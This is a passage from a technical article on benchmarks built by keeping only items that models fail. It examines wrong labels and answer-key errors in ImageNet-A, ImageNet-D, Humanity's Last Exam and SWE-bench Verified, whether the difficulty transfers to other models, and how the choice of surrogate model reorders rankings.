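The estimate is rough because the annotator marked 60 of the 200 images as unclear. The share of wrong labels would be 7% if all 60 were labeled correctly and 37% if none were. The comparison also doesn't show whether filtering raised the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A's photographs came mostly from iNaturalist and Flickr, so the relevant baseline is the share of those downloads that had a wrong tag, which the audit did not measure.

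#### Whether hand selection explains the exception

When Guo applied ImageNet-A's rule to ImageNet's photographs of the same 200 classes, 24% of the survivors had a wrong label, while the curve had predicted 60%. He traced most of this gap to the restricted list of answers. A model that can choose among only 200 classes cannot confuse an image with the other 800, so far fewer images survive, but the share with wrong labels hardly changes. With all 1,000 classes allowed, more images survived, 28% of them had a wrong label, and the curve's prediction was off by only 4 points.

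The restricted list explains why the filter produced 24% wrong labels instead of 60%, but not why the released set has only 10%. Hand selection could account for the rest of the drop. If 24% of the shortlist had wrong labels, the students would have reached 10% by picking wrongly labeled photographs about a third as often as correctly labeled ones. People who had memorised the classes could probably do that.

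The students could also skip any picture that looked doubtful, because they were choosing 80 dragonflies to include from a shortlist of 1,452. Someone who only removes bad images, as ImageNet-Hard's builders did with debatable labels, has to find a fault in an image before removing it, so unclear images tend to stay.

AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a model, offers some support for this explanation. Its builders kept a question only if at least two people judged it valid. By a comparable measure, 10.5% of its answers are disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo had expected AdVQA to have the higher share, and offered the validation step as an explanation only after seeing the result.

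His paper does not test the explanation for ImageNet-A. The replay used one ResNet-50 instead of two and omitted the limit on repeated confusions and the hand selection. A direct test would have people label random samples of the photographs from before and after the students made their selection, without knowing which sample each photograph came from.

### The human check on ImageNet-D

ImageNet-D's survivors went first to graduate students and then to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers judged up to 20 images per task, after practising on two examples with the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues told them the class and asked two yes-or-no questions about each image:

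- Can they recognise the desired object, which may have a rare background, texture, material or style?
- Can the object in the image "be used as" the desired object?

An image passed a worker's check if the answer to either question was yes.

Each task contained control images to catch careless workers. One image clearly belonged to the class, and several models had classified it correctly. Another clearly did not belong, such as a ladle when the class was "chair". Two others appeared twice, and the worker had to give the same answers both times. Zhang and colleagues discarded the responses of anyone who failed a control.

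Ten workers judged each image in a sample of ImageNet-D, with 91.09% agreement. In total, 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks of 20 images each, enough to cover at most 3,080 of the 4,835 images, and fewer once the control images are subtracted. The supplement does not define "agreement". If it means the share of yes votes, 91% could mean that one worker in ten objected to a typical image or that nearly everyone rejected 9% of the images, which would have quite different consequences for the labels.

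The control images show that the workers paid attention, but not that they could catch a subtly wrong image. Telling a ladle from a chair is much easier than noticing that a "plunger" has the strings of a racket. On control photographs with known labels, Guo's annotator never called a correct label wrong, but accepted four of the 14 wrong labels on which he or she reached a decision. If the checkers in the worked example missed wrong labels at that rate, 51 bad images would remain instead of 18, and 21% of the finished set would be wrong instead of 8%.

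#### Confirming a class is easier than naming it

Someone who reads the label "bench" before seeing a picture will probably accept any long flat surface with supports, even one they would have called a table or a diving board without the label. A classifier gets no such hint and has to pick one class from the whole list.

The question about use makes the check even more lenient, because many objects can serve as several things. The question is reasonable for objects in odd materials, since a leather backpack that holds books is a backpack. However, CLIP classified one ImageNet-D image labeled "spatula" as "measuring cup". A worker who agrees that the object would work as a spatula was never asked whether it would also work as a measuring cup, so a yes vote shows that the label is defensible but not that the model's answer is wrong.

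The 91.09% is therefore not a measure of human accuracy that can be compared with a model's 20%. To measure human accuracy, Zhang and colleagues could have trained people on the less familiar classes, then shown them the images without the label and asked them to choose from the same list of classes. The comparison would be even simpler for LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, which had to choose between the correct class and one wrong class, because people could answer the same two-option question.

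Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students' accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 90%. This is much closer to the figure one needs, because it refers to classifying images rather than confirming labels. But the students knew the 200 classes by heart, and students had also picked the images for clarity, so ordinary people would probably do worse. If about 10% of the labels are wrong, as Guo's annotator found, 90% may also be close to the highest score a careful person could get.

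### Exam questions, physics problems and code

Filtering can collect errors in a text benchmark's answer key just as it collects wrong labels in an image set. People could do well on HellaSwag only after many of its "wrong" endings, which were in fact reasonable, were replaced. These errors are harder to fix when only experts can tell whether an answer is right.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields. Guo lists it among the benchmarks that included a question only if all current models failed it. The reviewers lacked the expertise and time needed to check the answers. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later ran a bug bounty that paid members of the public for finding errors, and they recruited students to solve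 a sample of the questions.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts examine all 2,500 questions, with answers from several models as additional evidence. They confirmed 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions fixed only the wording of the question or the worked solution, so fewer than 1,143 official answers were found to be wrong.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision. They gained 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. The reviewers could see the models' answers, which may have biased some corrections towards them. Still, the size of the gains suggests that errors in the exam caused many of the original failures.

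#### Physics benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine six benchmarks, including the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For four of the six, the physicists looked only at questions on which every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had been marked wrong. The audit therefore filtered these four benchmarks by model failure, whether or not their builders had.

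On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 such failures and attributed only four to mistakes by the model. Many of the others were grading errors. In one case, the model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6), which equals the official answer of √6P/18, but the grading program gave it no credit. A failure filter that relies on such a program would keep questions that the model had answered correctly.

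The audit also selects questions by model failure, but it removes some failures instead of keeping them, so the corrected scores need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model averaged about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the rise comes almost entirely from the smaller number of questions. The physicists were right to remove flawed questions, but they did not look for flaws among the questions the model had answered "correctly". Some of those may also have been flawed, in which case the corrected score is too high. Auditing a random sample of all the questions would avoid this bias.

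#### Programming tasks

In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model must fix a bug in a program, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. The benchmark's builders had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound, rather than filtering by model failure.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company re-examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

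- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the task never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description had left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

This amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even though three people had approved each one. OpenAI did not examine the other 362 tasks in this audit, so the error rate for the full set could be higher.

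The audit also gives reason to doubt a model's success on faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a detail from the program's later release notes, so it had apparently been trained on material about the solution. A model can also match a wrong image label without having recognised anything, so a rising score on a test set full of errors does not always mean progress.

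OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

### Ways to find and remove the errors

The most thorough remedy is to have people inspect every item that a model gets wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this for samples of fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if at least one model disagreed with the official answer. They then corrected wrong official answers and removed badly written questions. For most of the benchmarks, faults in the data caused more than half of the models' failures. The models still made real errors, some of them on very simple questions.

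This method saves work on an ordinary benchmark because the models' answers match the key on most questions, but it saves none on a failure-filtered set because the surrogates failed on every item. It also misses faulty questions on which all the models' answers match the key, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as lower bounds.

#### Comparing weak and strong models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, reduce the work by looking at which models fail. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. On a question with a wrong key, stronger models should match the key less often. Their model of the probability that a given model matches the key is

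P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The value c is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, and d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. Land and Bikel fit each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag it if d = 0 fits the models' answers better.

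One test used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions to find suspicious items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabeled according to another language model, so the figure depends partly on that model being right.

This method cannot use the surrogates' answers on a failure-filtered set because they are all wrong. It needs answers from target models of different strengths, some of which match the label. It could also flag images that a builder wants to keep. For example, if stronger models relied more on misleading backgrounds, they would do worse on a bench in a swimming pool even though its label is correct. A low d can mean that an item has a wrong label, is ambiguous or is too difficult for every model, so people need to check the flagged items before deleting them.

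Vision-language models are not yet a safe substitute for human annotators in checking labels. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. Together, the models found about two thirds of the errors that his annotator had found in ImageNet-Hard's images from sources other than ImageNet, but only one of the 14 in ImageNet-A.

#### Reporting and verifying before release

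Guo asks builders to run their filter on a collection that people have already relabeled and to publish the share of wrong labels among the images that survive. For a new kind of image, he says they should also label a random sample of their own survivors. He wants model developers to report accuracy on corrected labels next to the original score, and maintainers to publish corrected answer sets that allow for several objects in one picture. Zhai and colleagues set a useful example for items that nobody can settle by publishing their 689 uncertain questions as a separate group, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

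Builders can also filter first and then keep only images whose labels hold up. Guo's 444 verified photographs, mentioned earlier, came from this procedure. He accepted a photograph only if both relabelings confirmed that it shows its labeled class and nothing else on the list. He also tried a milder and a stricter filter, again testing the 36 models that had taken no part in the filtering:

| Classifiers that had to fail | Photographs left | Confirmed photographs | Accuracy on all those left | Accuracy on the confirmed ones |
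|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 694 | 28% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 444 | 22% | 44% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 41 | 7% | 25% |

The same models average 79% on the full validation set. The rule is strict enough that it also discards correctly labeled scenes with several objects. Under the strictest filter, a builder would have to check about 46 photographs to find one that met the rule.

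## Whether the images stay hard for models outside the filter

Surrogates score zero on the images they helped select, so testing whether those images are hard for other models requires target models that were not used in the selection. The targets tested so far range from near-copies of a surrogate to systems with a different design and different training data. Failures by the less similar targets are stronger evidence that the images are hard for models in general.

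### Two standards for transfer

Researchers disagree about how badly a target model must do for the images to count as transferring. Basart, one of ImageNet-A's builders, sets a strict standard in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021): an unseen model must not do significantly better than the model used for filtering. Zhang and colleagues ask only for "low accuracy" and name no threshold.

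Whether the images transfer to a real model depends on the standard used. One target scores 28.2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on ImageNet's own photographs of the same 200 classes. The images transfer to this target by Zhang and colleagues' standard, because 28% is low, but not by Basart's, because 28% is far above zero. Reporting how much of its usual accuracy each target loses is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

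### The same design, trained again

A classifier starts from random weights and is usually trained on images in random order, so two runs of the same design classify some images differently. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, where guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. So very few of the images had passed the filter because of luck in the surrogates' training runs.

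This is partly because the filter was strict. Retraining a model is most likely to change its answers on borderline images, and the filter's crop and confidence rules had already removed most of those.

#### A surrogate that does not score zero

One of the four surrogates used to filter ImageNet-D was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's labels, and the filter should leave it with a score of exactly zero on the finished set. But in a comparison of training methods, Zhang and colleagues list a baseline ResNet50 that scores 10.22%. They don't explain the difference, and their full results for 25 models leave out plain ResNet50.

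The baseline may come from a different training run than the surrogate, or it may be the same network tested with a different list of possible answers or slightly different cropping and resizing. Any of these differences could turn some wrong answers into right ones. The score does look like that of a model outside the filter, because it falls between those of ResNet34 (9.68%) and ResNet101 (12.64%), neither of which was used to filter the images. If the baseline is a separate run, using it as the surrogate would have excluded about one ImageNet-D image in ten.

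#### The same design with altered training images

Several training methods that alter the training images, meant to make a classifier more robust, changed the scores on both sets only a little. On ImageNet-A, the best method Hendrycks and colleagues tried was CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. It raised a ResNet-50's score to 7.3%. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for pixel attacks, lowered the score to 1.68%.

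A method that raises accuracy on one failure-filtered set does not necessarily help on another. All four methods that Zhang and colleagues tested slightly lowered ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet-D, from 10.22% to between 8.75% and 10.09%. One of them, AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image, had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-D but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 3.8%.

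### Other designs trained on the same photographs

Changing the design made much more difference on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues tested about two dozen networks, all trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet:

| Model | Relation to the ResNet-50 surrogates | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | same design | 2.17% |
| DenseNet-121 | another convolutional network | 2.16% |
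| ResNet-101 | same family, more layers | 4.72% |
| ResNet-152 | same family, more layers still | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | modified ResNet | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-50 | modified ResNet | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | modified ResNet, more layers | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | vision transformer | 19% |
| DeiT-base | vision transformer, larger | 28.2% |

How much a model's design differs from ResNet-50's doesn't predict its score very well. Res2Net-152 is built on a ResNet, yet it does better than DeiT-small, which uses no convolutions. DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50 but does no better than a retrained ResNet-50. Within each family, larger models do better.

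Hendrycks and colleagues point out that part of DeiT's advantage may come from its training, which includes Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 6.6%. They still conclude that better architectures are a promising route to robustness, and Mixup's gain is too small to close the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-base.

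The ImageNet-A photographs were hard for every model family tested, and even the best of these models lost most of its usual accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with pixel attacks, citing earlier work in which most attacks made for one model fooled only models of the same family.

#### ImageNet-D's classifiers

In Zhang and colleagues' full results, the 17 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels score similarly on ImageNet-D, from 7.43% for VGG11 to 14.4% for ResNet152. The vision transformers do no better as a group than the convolutional networks, with ViT-L/16 scoring 9.27% and ViT-B/16 12.0%.

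Zhang and colleagues observe that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet also score higher on ImageNet-D. Among these 17 models, the correlation is about 0.65, but ten extra points on ImageNet go with fewer than three extra points on ImageNet-D. WideResNet50 beats ResNet34 by seven points on ImageNet but scores slightly lower on ImageNet-D.

The list doesn't include DeiT or Res2Net, the two designs that did best on ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues separately compared ViT with two later networks, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. The later networks were more accurate on the images with unusual backgrounds and slightly less accurate on those with unusual textures and materials.

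### Weaker models, and a counter-case from text

Weaker models also got almost all of the ImageNet-A images wrong, as expected for images that stronger models miss. SqueezeNet scored 1.12%, ResNet-18 scored 1.15%, and AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, scored 1.77%.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not assume that the images would stay hard for models outside the filter, because they knew of a counterexample in text. The counterexample was PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two proposed solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the study introducing PIQA found that BERT's errors did not reliably transfer to GPT-1, an earlier and weaker language model.

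The number of options can explain much of the contrast. Suppose a strong model fails on 200 two-option questions. A model guessing at random will get about 100 of them right, and so beat the strong model. If the strong model instead fails on 200 photographs with 200 possible classes, random guessing will get about one right. Weak models therefore score low on ImageNet-A whether or not they share a particular weakness with ResNet-50, so their low scores are poor evidence that they do.

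Citing the PIQA study, Basart claims more broadly that AFLite, the filter used for WinoGrande, does not produce examples that stay hard for less capable models. Results on other text benchmarks suggest otherwise. The MNLI questions that Phang and colleagues filtered with AFLite's method were hard for all their target models, and on HellaSwag the weaker model that had led on SWAG did even worse than BERT, the surrogate. The PIQA study shows that filtered text examples sometimes don't stay hard for weaker models, but it does not establish a general rule.

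### Broader training data

All the classifiers discussed so far were trained on the same set of about 1.2 million labeled photographs. If they fail on the same images because of this shared training data, a model trained on different data should classify some of those images correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in two ways while keeping the ResNet-50 design. In the first test, they trained the network on Places365, a large scene-recognition dataset, because earlier work had found that such networks learn different internal features. They then trained it further on ImageNet, and it scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50. This is a weak test of the idea because the ImageNet training may have erased those differences.

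They then took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and again finished training on the 1,000-class version. This model scored 11.41%, more than five times the baseline, but still misclassified more than 88% of the images. It is unclear from this result whether the extra classes or the extra photographs helped.

Zhang and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did better on ImageNet-D than the same network without that pretraining. The gain appeared in all three types of image and was largest for backgrounds.

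CLIP allows a closer comparison, because several of its image networks have counterparts trained on ImageNet's labels:

| Image network | Trained on ImageNet's labels | Trained by CLIP on captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 12.64% | 21.96% |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.07% | 21.61% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12.0% | 21.9% |

The CLIP version always scores 9 to 14 points higher on ImageNet-D, although it does worse than its counterpart on ImageNet. Three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, which should if anything lower the scores of CLIP targets. Training evidently matters more than the choice between a ResNet and a vision transformer. However, the models in the two columns differ in more than their training images. CLIP learns from captions and classifies by comparing a picture with text, and its relationship to the generator's text encoder may also have helped.

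### Vision-language models and the two-option question

Zhang and colleagues had LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 choose between the true class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated highest.

MiniGPT-4's 71.96% and the classifier ResNet101's 12.64% can't be compared directly, because MiniGPT-4 chose between two options and ResNet101 chose among 113 classes. Guessing would score about 50% on the first task and around 1% on the second.

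A rough correction for guessing puts the results in proportion. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. Applied to the full results, this gives:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | ImageNet, corrected | ImageNet-D, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVa | 79.32% | 49.65% | 59% | −1% |
| LLaVa-NeXT, 34B | 85.83% | 64.76% | 72% | 30% |
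| LLaVa-1.5 | 89.08% | 71.95% | 78% | 44% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 71.96% | 78% | 44% |
| LLaVa-NeXT, 13B | 86.83% | 72.9% | 74% | 46% |

Correcting for guessing doubles every drop in accuracy. MiniGPT-4's drop goes from the published 16.8 points to about 34, so part of its apparent resistance to ImageNet-D comes from the two-choice question format. The corrected numbers are still not equivalent to a classifier's top-1 accuracy, because choosing between two named objects is easier than finding the right one among a hundred, even without guessing.

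#### Who chose the wrong option

Assuming that a target guesses evenly is also generous. On ImageNet-D, the wrong option is always one that ViT-L/14 ranked above the true class, so a target that tends to make the same mistakes as ViT-L/14 will score below 50%.

LLaVa scores below 50% on two of the three types of image, with 52.89% on backgrounds, 40.53% on textures and 36.28% on materials. With 573 material images, the standard error is about two points, so chance cannot explain the materials score. On nearly two thirds of those images, LLaVa preferred the same wrong class as ViT-L/14.

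LLaVa is not fully independent of the surrogates, because it uses the image encoder of one of them, ViT-L/14. LLaVa-1.5 uses the encoder of another, ViT-L/14-336px. Only the language model and its connection to the encoder are new. Since LLaVa-1.5 picks the right answer 72% of the time, the encoder's output may well contain enough information to tell the two classes apart on many images that CLIP got wrong.

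The order of the options could also have helped the models. The published template puts the true class first, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention shuffling the order. Without shuffling, a model that always chose the first name would score 100%. Repeating the test with the order reversed would show how large this effect is. Comparing the classifiers' scores for only the same two classes would give them the same choice and make all the results comparable.

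#### Does a better model do worse?

Zhang and colleagues note that LLaVa-NeXT scores lower than LLaVa-1.5 on ImageNet-D but higher on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. They take this as a sign that ImageNet-D measures something other benchmarks miss.

The main results include LLaVa-NeXT only with a 34-billion-parameter language model. The supplement adds a version with Vicuna 13B, the language model that LLaVa-1.5 also uses. This version scores 72.9%, about a point above LLaVa-1.5. It does better on backgrounds (75.91% against 73.31%) and worse on materials (60.39% against 67.08%). With the same language model, then, LLaVa-NeXT is not worse overall, though its lead depends on backgrounds making up most of the set.

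### Models that came later

On ImageNet-A the difficulty mostly did not last. In 2021 OpenAI reported that its largest CLIP model scored about 77%, without any training on ImageNet's labels. A ResNet-101 that matched CLIP's accuracy on the original ImageNet scored about 3%. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%, so CLIP had closed most of the gap between models and people within two years of the dataset's release.

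The later evidence for ImageNet-D is more limited. AIMv2, a family of image encoders, appeared in November 2024, eight months after the dataset. *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (2024) describes pairing the encoder with a second network that had to generate pieces of the image and the accompanying text. The largest version reaches 89.5% on ImageNet with a classifier trained on its fixed features.

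Sahota, in *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, ran a smaller version of AIMv2 on all 4,835 images. With no training on the task, the model chose among the dataset's own class names and scored 41.92%, about twice as high as any CLIP target in the original results. The source is a tutorial by the company whose software it demonstrates, and the experiment was not peer reviewed. Sahota also reran CLIP ViT-B/32 and got 25.07%, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 21.61%. Differences in set-up can therefore move a score by three or four points, but they are unlikely to explain the gap of about seventeen points between AIMv2 and the rerun CLIP model.

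The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training method, because AIMv2's encoder is also larger than ViT-B/32 and cuts the image into much finer patches. The CLIP model closest to it in size is ViT-L/14, which scores zero because it was a surrogate. The result is mixed evidence of transfer, since a newer model got about two in five images right and failed on the rest.

Scores under the name ImageNet-D also need checking before anyone compares them, because Rusak and colleagues (2022) had already given that name to a different dataset. Theirs has six kinds of image, including paintings, clip art and quick sketches. It does not use generated images or filter by failure, and its results are often given as error rates.

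Filtered text benchmarks have generally stopped being hard too, as SWAG did for BERT and WinoGrande did for GPT-4. Humanity's Last Exam is more like the image sets because, according to Guo, it included a question only if all the models of its day failed it. By 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol answered nearly half of the exam's physics questions correctly.

Images that the surrogates get wrong are also hard for most other models of the same period, particularly those with similar training data, but they predict later models' errors much less reliably. The evidence therefore supports a narrower notion of transferable failure than Zhang and colleagues', which covers all unknown target models, whenever they appear.

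### Why the errors coincide

Accuracy on the survivors reflects how far a target's errors overlap with those of the surrogates. A simple way to express the overlap is the share of accuracy that filtering takes away:

share lost = 1 − (accuracy on survivors / accuracy on the pool).

This measure is 0 if the target model's errors are independent of the surrogates' errors and 1 if the target misclassifies every image that passed the filter. Calculating it requires the target's accuracy on the unfiltered pool. Nobody has published that accuracy for ImageNet-D or ImageNet-A, but the measure can be calculated for ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the pool is the original test set.

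CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 84% of its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs that Zhang and colleagues filtered with their surrogates. Guo's 36 target models fell from 79% to 22% accuracy on photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers had misclassified, a relative loss of 72%. Both losses would be close to zero if the tested models' errors were independent of the errors of the models used for filtering. At least three causes could explain the losses.

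#### Wrong labels

Models that see a wrongly labeled image correctly are all marked wrong together, which looks like agreement in error.

Guo's confirmed photographs can be used to estimate how much of the overlap this explains. The same 36 targets scored 44% on the survivors whose labels he could verify. Their accuracy on all verifiable photographs, filtered or not, is unknown but must lie between their usual 79% and 100%. They therefore lost between 44% and 56% of their accuracy on the survivors, compared with 72% before. This suggests that wrong labels and cluttered scenes account for perhaps a fifth to two fifths of the apparent overlap, and that the rest remains when the labels are correct.

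#### Real difficulty

As the theory of coincident failures predicts, even models with nothing else in common will fail on the same pictures when those pictures are hard for anyone, such as one of a dragonfly mostly covered by a leaf.

*ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* examined which properties of ImageNet pictures are associated with mistakes. Across four groups of models, the strongest associations were with texture, occlusion (something hides part of the object) and subcategory (the object is an unusual kind of its class). Partly hidden objects are difficult for people too, but an unusual texture or subcategory may be difficult only for a model trained on too few examples, so the associations do not separate real difficulty from gaps in training.

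#### Shared training data

Models trained on the same photographs have the same gaps. If ImageNet has few photographs of dragonflies from below, every network trained on it will have learned from few examples of that view, whatever its architecture.

The results on ImageNet-A fit this explanation well. Networks trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet scored 28% or lower. Training on ten times as many labeled photographs brought ResNet-50 to 11%, while CLIP, trained on captioned images from the web, reached about 77%. No change in training data could have produced a score that high if most of the test photographs were unclear or wrongly labeled, so most of ImageNet-A's difficulty must have come from what the earlier models had learned.

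ImageNet-D fits this pattern less well. Its CLIP targets were trained on the same data as three of the four surrogates, yet they did better than classifiers that shared training data with only one. Sharing training data makes models' errors more similar, but broader training also reduces the number of errors, and the second effect seems to have been larger here.

#### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

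Two models can both misclassify an image but give different wrong answers. The filters for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D do not distinguish this from both models giving the same wrong answer.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a swimming alligator that illustrates the scattered kind of error. As the frame changes, the classifier's answer jumps between unrelated classes, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Nothing in the water strongly resembles a lynx or a squirrel. The model seems to have detected too few useful features, and another model would probably give a different wrong answer.

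On materials, by contrast, LLaVa often preferred the same wrong class that had misled ViT-L/14. The encoder they share may fully explain this. The object may also look like the wrong class, or both models may be relying on the same misleading cue. Publishing each model's predicted class for every image, alongside the accuracies, would let other researchers count how often unrelated models give the same wrong answer. Images with high counts would be worth testing for a common cue.

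## How the choice of surrogates changes the ranking of models

Keeping only the images a surrogate gets wrong can make a benchmark unfair, even when those images are hard for every model. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 images right, and a weaker model C gets 800. With A as the surrogate, the test set is the 100 images A got wrong. If B fails on 60 of those and C on only 45, B scores 40% and C scores 55%, although C made twice as many mistakes on the full set. B ranks below C because its errors overlap more with A's. If C had been the surrogate, C would have scored zero and come last.

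### Eighteen surrogates on four tasks

Phang and colleagues tested how much the choice of surrogate matters. They ran AFLite on the test items alone, as described earlier, using each of 18 pretrained language models in turn as the surrogate. These ranged from MiniBERTa, a deliberately small relative of BERT, to versions of DeBERTa with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The four tasks were the sentence-pair tests MNLI and SNLI and the multiple-choice common-sense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

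Phang and colleagues used each of the 18 models as both a surrogate and a target. To use a model as a surrogate, they trained it on a small part of the task's training data (10% for MNLI and SNLI, 5,000 examples for the other tasks) and gave its representations to AFLite's linear classifiers. To use it as a target, they trained a separate copy on the full data. They ran each kind of training with three random seeds and averaged the results.

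Stronger surrogates generally produced harder test sets. Only the strongest, a large DeBERTa, pushed every target to 45% or below on MNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most targets stayed well above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect that the linear classifiers had more trouble finding easy items there because models had not yet mastered these tasks. But the weakest targets scored slightly higher as the surrogates got stronger, on every task except Cosmos QA.

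The order of the models changed from one surrogate to the next. With strong surrogates, the rankings on MNLI and SNLI were very different from those on the full test sets. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the stronger models still usually ranked higher, but their exact order depended on the surrogate.

Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank after filtering by a surrogate built from the same pretrained model. Almost every model fell, usually by several places, and none rose. The only models that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

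#### How much of this is noise

Phang and colleagues offer a milder interpretation of the unstable rankings, which is that a strong surrogate leaves mostly questions that are hard for every model. All the models then score close to chance, and small random differences decide their order. On the most heavily filtered MNLI questions, nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45%.

A rough calculation supports this. If 1,000 questions remain after filtering and a model gets 40% of them right, the standard error of its score is about 1.5 points. The standard error of the gap between two such models is about 2.2 points, if we treat their scores as independent. Eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be about 0.6 points apart, so the test couldn't reliably order neighboring models.

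Noise does not explain why models rank lower when they share a pretrained base with the surrogate. Chance alone would have tended to lower the models at the top and raise those in the lower half, but no model in the lower half rose when it shared a base with the surrogate. The theory of coincident errors predicts this penalty, because many of the same questions will be difficult for two models built on the same representations.

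A larger test set or a gentler filter reduces noise, but neither removes the penalty. A larger set would only measure the penalty more precisely.

#### Disputed questions decide the order

Five people had labeled each validation question in MNLI and SNLI, and a question was included only if at least three of them chose the same label. Average agreement on MNLI was 88.5% before filtering. It was 73.2% among the questions that the strongest surrogate's filter kept and 90.6% among those it removed in its first round. Since the lowest possible agreement is 60%, the kept questions include many on which only three of the five people agreed.

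On such a question, a model that gives the minority's answer gets no credit, although two of five people agreed with it. Differences between models therefore partly reflect how well each one predicts the majority answer on questions that people disagree on. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these questions and testing whether a model can predict how people's votes split, because simple accuracy does not measure the split.

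#### When people write the questions

Some dataset builders have people write questions that fool a model, instead of filtering existing ones. Phang and colleagues tested two such datasets on a smaller scale, training their models only on ordinary data for the same tasks.

ANLI, which has the same task as MNLI, collected examples meant to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. About half of the tested models scored at chance on the first round. On the later rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance, and RoBERTa-Large itself scored well below chance. AdversarialQA contains questions about short passages, and its three parts targeted BiDAF (an older network), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Scores generally fell as the targeted model got stronger, but the stronger tested models still outscored the weaker ones.

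Both datasets therefore seem to penalise the models their writers tried to fool. The evidence is thin, because only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were both targeted and tested, and Phang and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from it. They still consider adversarial test sets workable, provided that researchers evaluate a wide range of models and don't use the surrogates' own scores to show how hard a set is.

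### The bend at ResNet-50

A similar distortion is visible on ImageNet-A when many models are plotted together. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on ImageNet-A and many other test sets to find which models cope unusually well with unfamiliar images, rather than simply being more accurate on everything.

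#### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a new one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the new test but loses 14 points, while the first loses only five.

Their measure, *effective robustness*, compares a model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy:

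ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

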